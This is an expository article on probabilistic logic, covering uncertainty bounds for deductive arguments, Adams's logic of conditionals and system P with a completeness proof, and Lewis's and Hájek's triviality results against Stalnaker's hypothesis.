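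Their telephone survey shows a larger difference. Each of 1,000 premises states that a particular person is a Democrat and has an uncertainty of 0.02. The conclusion is that more than 900 of these people are Democrats. Any 901 premises entail this, but their uncertainties add up to about 18, which is useless as a bound because an uncertainty can't exceed 1. The conclusion is false only if at least 100 premises are false, so each premise has weight 1/100. The weighted bound is 1,000 × 0.02/100 = 0.2.

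Adams and Levine note that even this is much higher than most people would expect, because people tacitly assume that errors are independent. With three premises of uncertainty 0.1, independence would lower the uncertainty of "at least two are true" from 0.15 to 0.028. They regard independence as an inductive assumption, not a logical one. Some arguments that look purely deductive get most of their strength from this assumption, and they call these "deceptively deductive". In one example, 45 premises each state that two of ten names refer to the same thing. If every premise has an uncertainty of 0.1, the conclusion that all ten names refer to one thing can have an uncertainty of 0.5. But if the premises are independent reports, and every pattern of identities was equally likely beforehand, the conclusion's uncertainty is at most 0.02 even when each report has only a 2/3 chance of being correct.

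### The best bounds by linear programming

The weighted sum limits only how improbable a conclusion can be. An agent may also want to know how probable the conclusion can be, or may know the premises' probabilities only within some range. Theodore Hailperin, from 1965 on, and Nilsson (1986), in *Probabilistic Logic*, treated the whole problem as linear programming, a method for finding the largest or smallest value of a sum whose terms must satisfy linear equations and inequalities.

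The unknowns are the weights of the worlds, and the probability of each premise supplies a condition on them. Suppose we know that Ann gives both R and R → C probability 0.7, and we want bounds on her probability for C. Number the worlds as in her table, with rain and cold at world 1, rain only at world 2, cold only at world 3 and neither at world 4. The conditions are:

- x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ = 1, with no weight negative
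- x₁ + x₂ = 0.7 (the probability of R)
- x₁ + x₃ + x₄ = 0.7 (the probability of R → C)

Subtracting the last condition from the first gives x₂ = 0.3, so x₁ = 0.4 and x₃ + x₄ = 0.3. The probability of C is x₁ + x₃, which ranges from 0.4, when x₃ = 0, to 0.7, when x₃ = 0.3. Ann's actual value, 0.5, lies in this range. Nilsson shows that, in general, P(C) lies between P(R) + P(R → C) − 1 and P(R → C).

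Other premises can determine the conclusion's probability exactly. If P(R ∨ C) = 0.8 and P(R → C) = 0.7, then P(C) must be 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5, because every world where C is true satisfies both premises and every other world satisfies exactly one.

If we know only that the probability of a premise lies between a and b, two inequalities replace the equation and the method works as before. The method also detects incoherent opinions. If an agent gives R probability 0.2 and R → C probability 0.5, the program has no solution, because R → C is true whenever R is false and so must have probability at least 0.8.

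With N basic sentences there can be 2ᴺ worlds, and Nilsson considered the programs that arise in practice usually much too large to solve directly. The problem is also NP-hard, because a sentence can have probability 1 exactly when it can be true, and deciding whether a sentence can be true is the standard example of a hard problem in propositional logic. Nilsson suggested approximations, one of which gives 0.55 for C in Ann's case, midway between the bounds.

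### Several conclusions and non-classical logics

The match with classical logic depends on arguments having a single conclusion. An argument with several conclusions is classically valid if at least one conclusion is true whenever all the premises are. The argument from R ∨ ¬R to the two conclusions R and ¬R is therefore valid. But Ann gives R ∨ ¬R probability 1 without giving probability 1 to either conclusion. Égré and Ripley show that requiring arguments with several conclusions to preserve certainty yields supervaluationist logic, which counts a sentence as true only if it is true at every world of a model. Requiring them to preserve positive probability yields subvaluationist logic, which counts a sentence as true if it is true at some world. In that logic R and ¬R do not entail R ∧ ¬R. Ann, for example, gives R and ¬R positive probability but gives R ∧ ¬R probability 0.

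Another definition of validity treats premises and conclusions symmetrically. A counterexample must give every premise a probability of at least 1 − ε and every conclusion a probability below ε. At every world, a classically valid argument has a false premise or a true conclusion, so the probabilities that each premise is false and that each conclusion is true add up to at least 1. An argument with n premises and m conclusions therefore has no counterexample if ε is at most 1/(n + m). Each classically valid argument becomes valid once the threshold 1 − ε is high enough, but no threshold below 1 works for all of them.

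Other recent work changes the underlying logic. A classical probability function must give R and ¬R probabilities that add up to 1, even when the agent has almost no evidence either way. Basu and Jain (2026), in *Paracomplete Probabilities*, start from a logic in which φ ∨ ¬φ is not always valid. Its values 1 and 0 stand for the presence and absence of evidence, and an added operator ★ marks a sentence for which evidence is missing. The axiom φ ∨ ¬φ ∨ ★φ replaces the law of excluded middle. An agent can then give R probability 0.2 and ¬R probability 0.1, as long as ★R gets at least the remaining 0.7. Basu and Jain first proved the logic complete for assignments of 0 and 1, then used that result to prove it complete for probability functions.

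Borja Macías, Coniglio and Hernández-Tello (2026), in *Paraconsistent and paracomplete probabilities*, allow conflicting evidence as well as missing evidence, so even φ ∧ ¬φ can have positive probability. Their logic has six truth values and an operator ∘ that marks information as reliable. The classical laws hold again for sentences marked this way. Their completeness theorem shows that the probability functions satisfying their axioms are exactly those that come from a measure on a model, as Sernadas and colleagues had shown for classical logic. The theorem does not concern the validity of arguments.

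### What the unchanged language cannot express

No sentence in these systems states a probability, so the systems cannot negate a claim about probability or use one as a premise. Hailperin's method comes closest because it attaches a range of probabilities to each sentence. But the connectives do not apply to these ranges, and a range cannot express a comparison that gives no numbers, such as that rain is more likely than cold.

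The unchanged classical language also has only the material conditional, which is true whenever its antecedent is false. Let R be "it will rain" and C be "it will be cold". An agent who gives R probability 0.05 must give both R → C and R → ¬C probability at least 0.95, but few people would be nearly certain both that it will be cold if it rains and that it won't be cold if it rains.

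## Adams's logic of simple conditionals

Ordinary speakers reject many inferences that the material conditional makes valid. Adams, in *The Logic of Conditionals* (1965), collected nine of them. Three, slightly reworded, are:

- John will be on the 10 o'clock plane. So if he is not on the 10 o'clock plane, he will be on the 11 o'clock.
- If Brown wins the election, Smith will retire. So if Smith dies before the election and Brown wins, Smith will retire.
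- If Smith dies before the election, Brown will win. If Brown wins, Smith will retire. So if Smith dies before the election, Smith will retire.

An inference is classically valid if its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false. Adams thought that this test gives no clear answer for conditionals, because speakers have no settled standard for calling a conditional true when its antecedent turns out to be false. He asked instead when a speaker is justified in asserting a sentence. Suppose John sends a telegram saying that he will be on the 10 o'clock plane or, if not, on the 2 o'clock. The recipient has good reason to assert the premise of the first inference and to deny its conclusion.

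### Conditionals as bets

Adams proposed that a speaker is justified in asserting a sentence when a bet on it is justified. A bet on a conditional wins if the antecedent and consequent are both true, loses if the antecedent is true and the consequent false, and is called off if the antecedent is false. Ramsey and de Finetti had described conditionals in similar terms in the 1930s, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* recounts.

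To justify such a bet, it would be too much to require that it will probably win, since it wins only if the antecedent is true. It would be too little to require that it will probably not lose. Adams's example was the bet that if the Chinese are first on the moon, they will plant rice there. In 1965 this bet was unlikely to lose, but only because it was likely to be off. Adams therefore required that the bet be much more likely to win than to lose. This holds when P(A ∧ C) is a large share of P(A ∧ C) + P(A ∧ ¬C), which equals P(A). That share is the conditional probability of C given A, so the value of a conditional is

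P(A ⇒ C) = P(A ∧ C)/P(A) if P(A) > 0, and 1 if P(A) = 0.

Adams's thesis is that this number measures how assertable "if A, then C" is. Adams stipulated a value of 1 when the antecedent has probability 0 so that every conditional would have a value, and he called this choice arbitrary. As a result, A ⇒ C and A ⇒ ¬C both have the value 1 when A has probability 0.

The language contains the sentences of propositional logic, called factual sentences, and the conditionals A ⇒ C in which A and C are factual. No conditional occurs inside another sentence, so (A ⇒ B) ∨ (C ⇒ D) is not in the language. Adams could find no clear ordinary meaning for most disjunctions of conditionals, and the next section discusses attempts to add such compounds. A factual sentence φ has the same value as ⊤ ⇒ φ, where ⊤ is any tautology, so the proofs below need only consider conditionals. The uncertainty of A ⇒ C is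 one minus its value, and an argument is p-valid, as before, if the uncertainty of its conclusion never exceeds the sum of the uncertainties of its premises.

### Why transitivity fails

The third inference above has the form A ⇒ B, B ⇒ C, therefore A ⇒ C. Let D be "Smith dies before the election", W "Brown wins" and T "Smith retires", and suppose an agent spreads their confidence over three worlds:

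| World | D | W | T | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | 0.01 |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | 0.49 |
| 3 | no | no | no | 0.50 |

Brown wins in the only world where Smith dies, so D ⇒ W has uncertainty 0. The value of W ⇒ T is 0.49/0.50 = 0.98, so its uncertainty is 0.02. But Smith does not retire in the world where he dies, so D ⇒ T has value 0 and uncertainty 1. This exceeds the premises' total uncertainty of 0.02, so the inference is not p-valid.

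The same weights show that the second inference is invalid, because (D ∧ W) ⇒ T also has the value 0. They also show that contraposition, the step from A ⇒ C to ¬C ⇒ ¬A, is invalid. Suppose it rains and a game is cancelled in world 1, it rains and the game goes ahead in world 2, and it is dry and the game goes ahead in world 3. Then "if it rains, the game will go ahead" has the value 0.98, but "if the game does not go ahead, it will not have rained" has the value 0.

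Adams argued that when such an inference fails, learning the conclusion's antecedent would undermine a premise. An agent who learns that Smith has died should lower the probability of "if Brown wins, Smith will retire" from 0.98 to 0. In most conversations nobody expects the antecedent to have this effect, which may be why transitivity looks valid.

An argument that preserves certainty also preserves near-certainty if all its sentences are factual, but it may not if some are conditionals. A ⇒ C has the value 1 exactly when P(A ∧ ¬C) = 0, that is, when the material conditional A → C has probability 1. An argument therefore preserves certainty exactly when it is classically valid with → in place of ⇒. Transitivity, for example, preserves certainty but not near-certainty. Adams used this difference to explain why the puzzling inferences are hard to find in mathematics, where premises are normally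 certain.

The difference depends on the stipulated value 1. Gilio and Sanfilippo (2013), in *Probabilistic entailment in the setting of coherence*, follow de Finetti in letting an agent choose a probability for C given A even when A has probability 0. An agent can then be certain of C given A and still assign any probability to ¬A given ¬C, so contraposition fails even when its premise is certain. If the premises can all be certain together, an argument is p-valid in this setting exactly when it preserves certainty.

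### System P

Adams stated in 1965 that, given finitely many premises, eight rules yield every conclusion that is guaranteed to be nearly certain when the premises are. A set of six rules yields the same conclusions. In *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?*, Lehmann and Magidor present these six rules as system P, the logic of "preferential" reasoning, which they and Sarit Kraus had developed for drawing sensible conclusions from rules with exceptions.

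| Rule | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | none | A ⇒ A |
| Left logical equivalence | A ⇒ C, where A and B are logically equivalent | B ⇒ C |
| Right weakening | A ⇒ B, where B entails C | A ⇒ C |
| And | A ⇒ B and A ⇒ C | A ⇒ (B ∧ C) |
| Or | A ⇒ C and B ⇒ C | (A ∨ B) ⇒ C |
| Cautious monotonicity | A ⇒ B and A ⇒ C | (A ∧ B) ⇒ C |

The first three rules clearly never raise uncertainty. For each of the others, let u₁ and u₂ be the uncertainties of the premises. If the conclusion's antecedent has probability 0, the conclusion has uncertainty 0, so we can assume that the antecedent has positive probability.

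Given A, the conclusion of the **And** rule fails only if B or C fails, so its uncertainty is at most P(¬B given A) + P(¬C given A) = u₁ + u₂.

**Or.** The uncertainty of the conclusion is P((A ∨ B) ∧ ¬C)/P(A ∨ B). The numerator is at most P(A ∧ ¬C) + P(B ∧ ¬C), and the denominator is at least P(A) and at least P(B). The fraction is therefore at most P(A ∧ ¬C)/P(A) + P(B ∧ ¬C)/P(B) = u₁ + u₂. If A or B has probability 0, its term is 0.

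**Cautious monotonicity.** If u₁ + u₂ is 1 or more, the bound holds because no uncertainty exceeds 1. Otherwise, the uncertainty of the conclusion is P(A ∧ B ∧ ¬C)/P(A ∧ B). The numerator is at most P(A ∧ ¬C) = u₂P(A), and the denominator is (1 − u₁)P(A), so the fraction is at most u₂/(1 − u₁). Now

(u₁ + u₂)(1 − u₁) = u₂ + u₁(1 − u₁ − u₂) ≥ u₂,

because u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1. Dividing by 1 − u₁ gives u₂/(1 − u₁) ≤ u₁ + u₂.

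The rule that infers (A ∧ B) ⇒ C from A ⇒ C for any B is invalid. Cautious monotonicity replaces it, and lets an agent add B to the antecedent only if B is expected given A. In the election example, Smith's death is not expected given that Brown wins, so it cannot be added to the antecedent.

System P also has a safe substitute for transitivity, called cut, which allows the inference from A ⇒ B and (A ∧ B) ⇒ C to A ⇒ C. According to *A Symbolic Approach to Reasoning with Linguistic Quantifiers* (2013), the three inference rules in Adams's 1975 book were cut, Or and cautious monotonicity. Cut does not apply to the election premises, because (D ∧ W) ⇒ T has the value 0.

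These bounds do not yet show that everything derivable in system P is p-valid, because a proof may use the same premise several times, and adding up uncertainties step by step counts it each time. If a proof uses premises N times in all, the bounds imply only that the conclusion's uncertainty is at most N times that of the most uncertain premise. This is enough to preserve near-certainty, since the conclusion's uncertainty is below ε whenever every premise's uncertainty is below ε/N. The sharper bound, which counts each premise once, follows from the completeness proof.

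### The quasi-conjunction and a test for entailment

A world verifies A ⇒ C if A and C are both true there, and falsifies it if A is true and C is false. If A is false, the world does neither. These cases correspond to a conditional bet being won, lost or called off.

The quasi-conjunction of a set S of conditionals A₁ ⇒ C₁, …, Aₙ ⇒ Cₙ is the single conditional H ⇒ K, where H is the disjunction A₁ ∨ … ∨ Aₙ and K is the conjunction of the material conditionals A₁ → C₁, …, Aₙ → Cₙ. A world falsifies H ⇒ K if it falsifies at least one member of S, and verifies it if it verifies at least one member and falsifies none. In betting terms, members that are called off don't count, and the combined bet wins only if all the others win.

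The uncertainty of the quasi-conjunction is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the members of S. If P(H) > 0, its uncertainty is P(H ∧ ¬K)/P(H). Some member is false in every world where H ∧ ¬K is true, so the numerator is at most the sum of the probabilities P(Aᵢ ∧ ¬Cᵢ). Since P(H) is at least P(Aᵢ) for every i, dividing by P(H) gives the bound.

The test for whether finitely many premises entail A ⇒ C uses only truth values. The premises pass it if A classically entails C, or if some non-empty set S of them meets two conditions:

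- (a) Every world that falsifies A ⇒ C falsifies a member of S.
- (b) Every world that verifies a member of S and falsifies none verifies A ⇒ C.

The Cut rule, which infers A ⇒ C from A ⇒ B and (A ∧ B) ⇒ C, passes the test. The quasi-conjunction of the premises is equivalent to A ⇒ (B ∧ C). A world that verifies this conditional also verifies A ⇒ C, and a world that falsifies A ⇒ C falsifies one of the premises.

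The test has to consider subsets because an irrelevant premise can spoil condition (b). Suppose the premises are A ⇒ C and an unrelated conditional F ⇒ G, and the conclusion is A ⇒ C. A world where A is false and F and G are true verifies the second premise and falsifies neither, but does not verify the conclusion. The set containing only A ⇒ C passes. Vann McGee proved in 1981 that no logic with finitely many truth values yields these entailments merely by preserving a fixed set of favoured values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the test is consistent with McGee's theorem because it searches through subsets of the premises as well as preserving values.

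### The completeness proof

For finitely many premises and a conclusion A ⇒ C, the following are equivalent:

1. System P derives A ⇒ C from the premises.
2. The argument preserves near-certainty.
3. The premises pass the test for A ⇒ C.
4. The argument is p-valid.

The previous part showed that 1 implies 2. Condition 4 also implies 2, by the same argument as for factual sentences. It remains to show that 3 implies both 4 and 1, and that 2 implies 3.

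**3 implies 4.** If A entails C, the conclusion has uncertainty 0. Otherwise, take a set S that meets conditions (a) and (b), and assume that P(A) > 0. Let f and v be the probabilities that a world falsifies and verifies A ⇒ C, and let f′ and v′ be the same probabilities for the quasi-conjunction of S. Condition (a) gives f ≤ f′, and condition (b) gives v ≥ v′. If f = 0, the conclusion has uncertainty 0. Otherwise f′ is positive, and f/(f + v) ≤ f′/(f′ + v′), because fv′ ≤ f′v. The left side is the uncertainty of A ⇒ C, and the right side is the uncertainty of the quasi-conjunction, which is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the members of S.

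**From 3 to 1.** If A entails C, reflexivity gives A ⇒ A and right weakening gives A ⇒ C. Otherwise, take a set S that meets the two conditions. System P first derives the quasi-conjunction H ⇒ K. For each member Aᵢ ⇒ Cᵢ:

1. Aᵢ ⇒ (Aᵢ → Cᵢ), by right weakening.
2. (H ∧ ¬Aᵢ) ⇒ (Aᵢ → Cᵢ), by reflexivity and right weakening, since Aᵢ → Cᵢ is true whenever Aᵢ is false.
3. H ⇒ (Aᵢ → Cᵢ), from steps 1 and 2 by Or, since Aᵢ ∨ (H ∧ ¬Aᵢ) is equivalent to H.

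The rule And joins these conclusions into H ⇒ K. The rest of the derivation uses condition (b), which means that H ∧ K entails A ∧ C, and condition (a), which implies that A ∧ ¬H entails C.

4. H ⇒ (A ∧ C), from H ⇒ K and H ⇒ H by And and right weakening.
5. (H ∨ A) ⇒ A, from H ⇒ A and A ⇒ A by Or.
6. (H ∨ A) ⇒ (A → C), from H ⇒ (A → C) and (A ∧ ¬H) ⇒ (A → C) by Or.
7. A ⇒ (A → C), from steps 5 and 6 by cautious monotonicity, since (H ∨ A) ∧ A is equivalent to A.
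8. A ⇒ C, from step 7 and A ⇒ A by And and right weakening.

**From 2 to 3.** If the premises fail the test, the proof constructs probability functions that make every premise nearly certain and give A ⇒ C the value 0. It needs only the atoms as worlds, where an atom is a sentence that fixes whether each basic sentence in the argument is true or false.

We start with the set of all the premises. This set fails the test, so some atom breaks condition (a) or condition (b). If an atom makes A true and C false and falsifies no premise in the set, we choose it and stop. Otherwise, some atom verifies at least one premise in the set, falsifies none, and does not verify A ⇒ C. This atom does not falsify A ⇒ C either, because we would then have stopped, so it makes A false. We put it in the top layer, remove from the set every premise whose antecedent it makes true, and repeat the search with the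 remaining premises to find the next layer.

Each round removes at least one premise, so the search ends. If no premises remain, the search chooses any atom where A is true and C is false. Such an atom exists because A does not entail C. The result is a finite sequence of atoms in which A is true only at the last, where C is false. The first atom that makes a premise's antecedent true also verifies that premise, because the premise was still in the set when the search chose that atom.

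Suppose the layers have weights proportional to 1, ε, ε² and so on, for some small ε. If a premise's antecedent first becomes true at an atom of weight x, that atom verifies the premise, and all the later atoms together weigh less than x(ε + ε² + …) = xε/(1 − ε). The premise's uncertainty is therefore less than ε. A premise whose antecedent is false at every chosen atom has uncertainty 0. But A ⇒ C has the value 0 however small ε is, so the argument does not preserve near-certainty.

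In the election example, the search first finds the atom where Smith lives, Brown wins and Smith retires. This atom verifies W ⇒ T and makes D false, so only D ⇒ W remains. The search then finds the atom where Smith dies, Brown wins and Smith does not retire, which falsifies the conclusion but not D ⇒ W. With ε = 1/49, these two atoms have the same relative weights as worlds 2 and 1 in the table.

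The proof can use finitely many atoms instead of maximal consistent sets because the argument contains finitely many basic sentences and no conditional occurs inside another. The sequence has at most one more atom than the argument has premises. Lehmann and Magidor used a search of this kind to show that deciding entailment is no harder, in complexity class, than deciding whether a propositional sentence is a tautology.

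### When classical logic is safe

The test shows that an agent can safely treat conditional premises as material conditionals when the conclusion is factual rather than conditional. Suppose φ is factual and follows classically from the premises with → in place of ⇒. Then φ is true at every world that falsifies no premise, so the set of all the premises meets both conditions for ⊤ ⇒ φ.

A conditional A ⇒ C follows from factual premises alone only if the premises entail both A and C, or A entails C by itself. This is why "John will be on the 10 o'clock plane" does not support any interesting conditional about what happens if he is not on it.

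In mathematics, one may assume A, prove C and conclude "if A, then C". This rule, conditionalization, fails for ⇒, and Adams showed that adding it to the logic would make ⇒ equivalent to →. Suppose some premises classically entail A → C. Then the premises together with A classically entail C. Because C is factual, this argument is p-valid, so conditionalization would yield A ⇒ C from the premises alone. Adding transitivity, contraposition or the step from A ∨ C to ¬A ⇒ C has the same effect.

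### Infinitely many premises

The equivalence fails for infinite sets of premises. Adams noted in 1965 that an infinite set can entail a conditional that none of its finite subsets entails, and his 1975 book gave an example of such a failure of compactness. Lehmann and Magidor use a closely related sequence. Let pₙ say that some unknown whole number, 0 or greater, is at most n. For every n, the premises include

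pₙ ⇒ pₙ₊₁ and pₙ₊₁ ⇒ ¬pₙ.

The first is trivial under this reading. The second means that if the number is at most n + 1, it is exactly n + 1.

Suppose every premise has probability at least 0.9. Then P(pₙ ∧ pₙ₊₁) is at least 0.9 × P(pₙ) and at most 0.1 × P(pₙ₊₁), so pₙ₊₁ is at least nine times as probable as pₙ. P(p₀) is therefore at most 1/9ⁿ for every n, so P(p₀) = 0. By Adams's stipulation, p₀ ⇒ ¬p₀ then has the value 1, so the infinite set of premises entails it.

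No finite subset entails p₀ ⇒ ¬p₀. If a subset mentions only p₀ to pₙ, a probability distribution can give almost all the weight to the number n, a fraction ε of that to n − 1, and so on down to 0. Every premise in the subset is then nearly certain, but p₀ has positive probability, so p₀ ⇒ ¬p₀ has the value 0. Therefore, as with the 1/n set, neither system P nor any other sound finitary system derives p₀ ⇒ ¬p₀ from the whole set.

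This failure also comes from using real-valued probabilities. Lehmann and Magidor also interpret A ⇒ C without numbers, by ordering states from more to less normal and requiring C to be true at the most normal states where A is true. Under this interpretation, system P is strongly complete, even for infinite sets of premises. Infinitesimal probabilities give a similar result, as a later section describes.

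Adams's 1986 paper *On the logic of high probability* extends the theory to arguments with finitely many premises and several alternative conclusions. Such an argument is valid if the product of the conclusions' uncertainties never exceeds the sum of the premises' uncertainties. If it is invalid and has m conclusions, all the premises can be arbitrarily close to certain while every conclusion has an uncertainty of at least 1/m. These theorems cover only finite sets, so they do not restore compactness.

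### An agent with stable preferences

The layers in the completeness proof need not represent probabilities. *A Characterization of Probabilistic Entailment in Adams' Logic of Conditionals* (Bamber, 1995) showed that the same entailments apply to the choices of an agent with stable preferences.

Suppose there is one object for each atom, and an agent ranks these objects, possibly with ties, along with the option of taking nothing. A ⇒ C describes the agent's choices if, when the agent may take one of the objects for which A is true or take nothing, the agent always takes one for which C is true or takes nothing. Bamber proved that finitely many premises entail a conclusion in Adams's logic exactly when the conclusion describes the choices of every agent whose choices all the premises describe.

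Choosing from a menu illustrates cautious monotonicity. Suppose that when a restaurant offers all its fish dishes, Dana always picks one that is both spicy and grilled. If the restaurant offers only the spicy fish dishes, Dana's favourites are still available and still the best, so Dana picks a grilled one. Strengthening the antecedent in other ways can fail. If the restaurant offers only the fish soups, Dana's favourites may be gone, and Dana may pick a mild soup.

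The layered construction proves half of the equivalence. If the premises fail the test, suppose the agent prefers objects in higher layers to those in lower ones, and would rather take nothing than an object outside the layers. Among the objects that make a premise's antecedent true, the agent takes the one in the highest layer, which verifies the premise. If the layers contain no such object, the agent takes nothing. Every premise therefore describes the agent. But when choosing among the objects for which A is true, the agent takes the one in the last layer, for which C is false.

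The other half of the proof is to show that each rule of system P holds for every such agent, as cautious monotonicity does for Dana. Bamber's own proof uses a theorem from Adams's 1986 paper that replaces probability functions with orderings of sentences.

Bamber also measures how "important" each atom is, so that A ⇒ C can mean that C is true in all the important instances of A. The same inferences are valid whether the conditional is read as "nearly all" or as "all important". The logic requires exceptions to rank below the normal cases, but they need not be rare.

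### Is the logic still too strong?

Adams's logic rejects contraposition but accepts modus tollens, the step from A ⇒ C and ¬C to ¬A, because its conclusion is factual. It also rejects transitivity but accepts the step from A, A ⇒ B and B ⇒ C to C. In *Dynamic Probabilistic Entailment*, van Rooij and Mirabile (2022) argue that this combination is wrong when the factual premise is new information.

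In their example, Lucy's mother believes that if Lucy does well in her interview at a bank, the bank will hire her. She then learns that the bank will not hire Lucy. She need not conclude that Lucy did badly, because she can easily think of other explanations, such as strong competition. The same explanations give her reason to doubt the contrapositive, "if the bank does not hire Lucy, she did not do well".

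Van Rooij and Mirabile tested this with 159 participants, who saw either contraposition and modus tollens or transitivity and its factual counterpart. Each participant read three short stories and judged whether a character could draw the conditional conclusion. They then read that the character had learned a new fact, and judged whether the character could draw the factual conclusion. Between 70% and 87% rejected the arguments, whether conditional or factual. These figures count "I do not know" as a rejection, but at most 10% of answers were of that kind.

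The data show that people do not simply add new facts to their old premises when they reason. They do not show that modus tollens is not p-valid, because p-validity concerns premises that an agent holds at the same time. Suppose that, before the news, Lucy's mother gives "did well and hired" probability 0.81, "did well and not hired" 0.09 and "did badly and not hired" 0.10. The conditional then has the value 0.81/0.90 = 0.9, but "not hired" has probability only 0.19. After the news, "not hired" has probability 1, but the conditional has the value 0, and she gives "did badly" only 0.10/0.19, or about 0.53. The premises are not both probable at either time, so modus tollens does not guarantee that the conclusion is probable.

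A reviewer made a similar objection to van Rooij and Mirabile, suggesting that participants gave up the conditional when they heard the news and so judged the argument valid but unsound. Van Rooij and Mirabile replied that one could likewise explain away the rejection of contraposition by saying that people give up the conditional when they suppose its consequent false. They acknowledged that separating the explanations would require further experiments. Asking participants how confident they were in the premises after the news, for example, would have tested the reviewer's suggestion directly.

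Adams recognised in 1965 that his logic treats probabilities as fixed, whereas new information can make an agent withdraw an earlier assertion. To account for this, van Rooij and Mirabile propose a second consequence relation for new facts. A factual conclusion ψ follows from the old premises and a new fact φ if the old premises entail φ ⇒ ψ in Adams's logic. Modus tollens then fails for new facts, since ¬A does not follow from A ⇒ B and the new fact ¬B, because contraposition fails in Adams's logic. Similarly, C does not follow from A ⇒ B, B ⇒ C and the new fact A, because transitivity fails.

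Modus ponens remains valid for a single new fact, since A ⇒ C entails itself, but further facts can defeat it. An agent who accepts A ⇒ C and learns both A and ¬C cannot conclude C. The proposal also invalidates an inference with no conditionals in it. An agent who believes it will rain or snow and then learns it will not rain cannot conclude that it will snow. Their example is Amsterdam in December, where "rain or snow" is probable mainly because rain is, so learning that it will not rain removes most of the reason for believing it.

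## Nested conditionals and Lewis's triviality theorem

Adams's logic has no sentences that negate a conditional, join it to another sentence or place it inside another conditional. English allows all three. For example, people easily understand "If the outcome was even, then if it was low, it was a two", which has one conditional inside another.

The simplest way to allow such compounds is to make A ⇒ C an ordinary sentence, true or false at each world. Sentences of the form w(φ) ≥ r are ordinary in this sense, which is why probability operators can nest without trouble. Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1970 that the conditional could be an ordinary sentence and keep the value Adams gave it. Stalnaker's hypothesis is that

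P(A ⇒ C) = P(C given A) whenever P(A) > 0,

for all sentences A and C, including those that contain ⇒. For Adams this number was only a value attached to a simple conditional. For Stalnaker it was the probability that a sentence is true, so it had to obey the laws of probability. In 1976 David Lewis proved that it cannot, except in trivial cases.

### Lewis's proof

An agent who learns B should normally conditionalize on B, which means replacing P with the function that gives each sentence φ the probability P(φ given B). Lewis considered a class of probability functions, such as all those that could represent someone's beliefs, and assumed that the hypothesis holds for every function in the class, with ⇒ meaning the same thing throughout. He also assumed that the class is closed under conditionalizing, so an agent who starts with a function in the class still has one after learning something.

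Take any function P in the class, and let A ∧ C and A ∧ ¬C both have positive probability.

1. P(A ⇒ C) = P(A ⇒ C given C) × P(C) + P(A ⇒ C given ¬C) × P(¬C), by the law of total probability.
2. P(A ⇒ C given C) = P(C given A ∧ C) = 1, by applying the hypothesis to the function that results from learning C.
3. P(A ⇒ C given ¬C) = P(C given A ∧ ¬C) = 0, by applying it to the function that results from learning ¬C.
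4. P(A ⇒ C) = 1 × P(C) + 0 × P(¬C) = P(C).

By the hypothesis, P(A ⇒ C) is also P(C given A). So P(C given A) = P(C), and learning A never changes the probability of C. But if A is "the die landed even" and C is "it landed six", P(C given A) is 1/3 and P(C) is 1/6. The contradiction is avoided only in languages without three possible sentences that exclude one another. If C, D and E are three such sentences with positive probability, and A is C ∨ D, then P(C given A) is greater than P(C).

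Stalnaker abandoned the hypothesis and said so in a letter to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen in January 1974 (Demir 2017, *Stalnaker's Hypothesis*). Others looked for gaps in the proof. One objection was that C and ¬C cannot both be all that someone learns, because the negation of a specific piece of evidence is too unspecific. Lewis (1986), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, answered by replacing C and ¬C with any finite list of mutually exclusive items of evidence, one of which must be true. If C is on the list, every other item rules it out, so every term but one is zero and P(C given A) = P(C) follows as before.

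Another objection was that a sensible agent never becomes completely certain of the evidence. Lewis proved a similar result for agents who only raise the probability of the evidence to some value below 1. He acknowledged that his proofs do not apply to a conditional whose meaning varies with the probability function.

### Hájek's counting argument

Alan Hájek's argument from 1989 needs only one probability function. Suppose there are three equally likely worlds, and let a and b be sentences that are each true at just one world, a different one for each. The probability of a given a ∨ b is 1/2. But every set of these worlds has probability 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so (a ∨ b) ⇒ a cannot have probability 1/2, whichever worlds it is true at. In *The fall of Adams thesis*, Hájek states the general result that whenever a probability function takes only finitely many values, there are more distinct conditional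 probabilities than probabilities of conditionals.

Stalnaker's own account of conditionals illustrates the problem. On this account, A ⇒ C is true at a world if C is true at the most similar world where A is true. At the third world, the most similar world where a ∨ b is true is either the first or the second, so (a ∨ b) ⇒ a has probability 2/3 or 1/3.

Demir objects that Hájek's proof is circular because it assumes that the probability of a conditional is a sum of the weights of worlds, which the hypothesis would rule out. But this assumption follows from treating a conditional as an ordinary sentence about the original worlds, so it is not simply the denial of the hypothesis. Demir is right that a defender of the hypothesis can reject the assumption, as in some of the replies below.

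### Two sentences to test the replies

Suppose someone has rolled a fair die but not yet revealed the outcome. Call 1, 2 and 3 "low", and consider two sentences:

- *Nested:* if it was even, then if it was low, it was a two.
- *Conjunction:* if it was even, it was a two, and if it was odd, it was a one.

The nested sentence seems certain, because two is the only outcome that is both even and low. The conjunction seems to say that the outcome was one or two, which has probability 1/3. The main replies to Lewis give these values:

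| Reply | Nested | Conjunction |
|---|---|---|
| Conditionals express no proposition | 1 | left open |
| Sequences of worlds | 5/9 | 1/9 |
| McGee's axioms | 1 | 1/9 |
| Third truth value | 1 | 1/3 |
| Betting prices | 5/9 | 1/9 |

### Conditionals that express no proposition

Adams, Allan Gibbard and Edgington (1986) deny that a conditional is a true or false claim about the world. On their view, its "probability" is not the probability that anything is true, so the law of total probability need not apply to it.

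Ciardelli and Ommundsen, in *Probabilities of conditionals*, argue that ordinary judgments support this view. The probability of "if it was low, it was a two" is 1/3, and the probability of "even" is 1/2. If the conditional behaved like an ordinary sentence, its conjunction with "even" would have a probability of at most 1/3, so its probability given "even" would be at most (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. But someone who learns that it was even should be certain that if it was low, it was a two.

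Some people may doubt that the probability of a conditional is a conditional probability because they average over cases. You draw a ticket from one of two boxes, chosen at random. Box 1 has 90 red tickets out of 100, and 81 of the red ones have a dot. Box 2 has 10 red tickets out of 100, and one of the red ones has a dot. How likely is it that if you drew a red ticket, it had a dot? Averaging over the boxes gives 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/2 × 0.1 = 0.5. But all the tickets are equally likely, and 82 of the 100 red ones have a dot, so the answer is 0.82. The averaging uses line 1 of Lewis's proof, a step that on this view is a fallacy when applied to conditionals.

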